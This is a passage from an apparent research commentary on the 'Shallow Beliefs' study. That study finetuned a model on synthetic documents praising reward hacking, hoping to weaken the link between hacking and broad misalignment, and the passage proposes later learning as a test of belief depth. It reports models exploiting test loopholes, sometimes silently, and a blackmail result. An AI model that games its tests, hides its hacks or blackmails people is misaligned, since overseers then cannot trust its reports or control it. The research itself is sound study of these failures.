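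Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to break. This is plausible because a text arguing that hacking is no sign of misalignment mentions the two together, and language models often learn a claim from documents that warn against it. The researchers did not measure the link directly. They could have asked the model, before and after training on the documents, how likely an AI that hacks its tests is to lie to its users.

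A model that approves of hacking might think hacking is harmless, or it might have begun to act as a character who likes breaking rules. Either would lead to favourable answers on many of the belief tests, but only the belief that hacking is harmless should protect the model. The blackmail result gives some support to the rule-breaking explanation, and Jose and Stastny suggest that the model may have viewed the documents' message negatively.

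The model may also have learned a slightly different lesson from the documents than the one it needed. The magazine article praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell people about them, but in the programming problems the model was rewarded for exploiting a loophole whether or not it reported doing so. A model could reasonably conclude from the article that silent hacking is bad behaviour. This model seems to have drawn a broader lesson, because it rated its own hacked solutions more favourably after reading the documents. However, many of the other belief questions would not distinguish between the two lessons. One is whether a standards body has published rules on testing AI systems for loopholes, which a model can answer from the invented history without any view on whether it should cheat.

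Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They used one model, one set of programming problems and one main set of documents, and they trained with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. Their document set was also small compared with what a company might use to teach a constitution. But a larger set may not solve the problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, broad misalignment was lowest, at 0.19, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 0.26 with 1.8 billion. The method also worked less consistently on a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

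### Later learning as a test of belief

A person who thinks bluffing is fair in poker can bluff all evening without becoming dishonest at work. Someone who says bluffing is fair but privately regards it as lying might find it harder to keep the habit out of the rest of their life. Both would answer questions about poker the same way, and the difference would appear only after they had played for a while.

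Something similar can happen in a language model. Its answers depend on its current weights, but what it learns from further training also depends on how those weights connect one behaviour to another, as in the geometric account of the bird names. Two models could therefore do equally well on every test of belief depth and still learn different things from the same new data.

This makes later learning a useful additional test, but not necessarily a more accurate measure of belief. The consequentialism documents influenced later learning by reporting a correlation, which a model could learn as a simple association between two traits. A model could also sincerely represent hacking as harmless and still become misaligned, because practising deception on tests directly strengthens other kinds of deception. *Shallow Beliefs* therefore shows that professed belief poorly predicted later learning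 in this case, but it doesn't establish that the belief was shallow.

A rejected theory that competes with an entrenched one could produce the same mismatch. Llama was trained on a great deal of chemistry in which burning consumes oxygen. Training it on documents about phlogiston might make it defend the theory in a debate while it still learned new chemistry in terms of oxygen. Adding an invented metal to its chemistry would probably be easier than replacing oxygen with phlogiston, because the metal has no rival description. Pretraining text also tends to use phlogiston as an example of discredited science. If praise for reward hacking strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, praise for phlogiston might make a model more receptive to other discredited ideas.

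Researchers could test this with a fact stated in neutral terms. After training a model on Cavendish's version of phlogiston theory, they would finetune it on reports that the powder left by roasting an invented metal needs unusually large amounts of charcoal to turn back into metal. On Cavendish's theory, the metal must be rich in phlogiston, which joins with oxygen to form water during roasting, so the powder should contain more water than usual. In modern chemistry, it should contain more oxygen than usual. The researchers would then ask the model what the powder contains, without mentioning either theory. If the model had defended phlogiston in every debate but now expected extra oxygen, it would still be using modern chemistry to interpret new facts.
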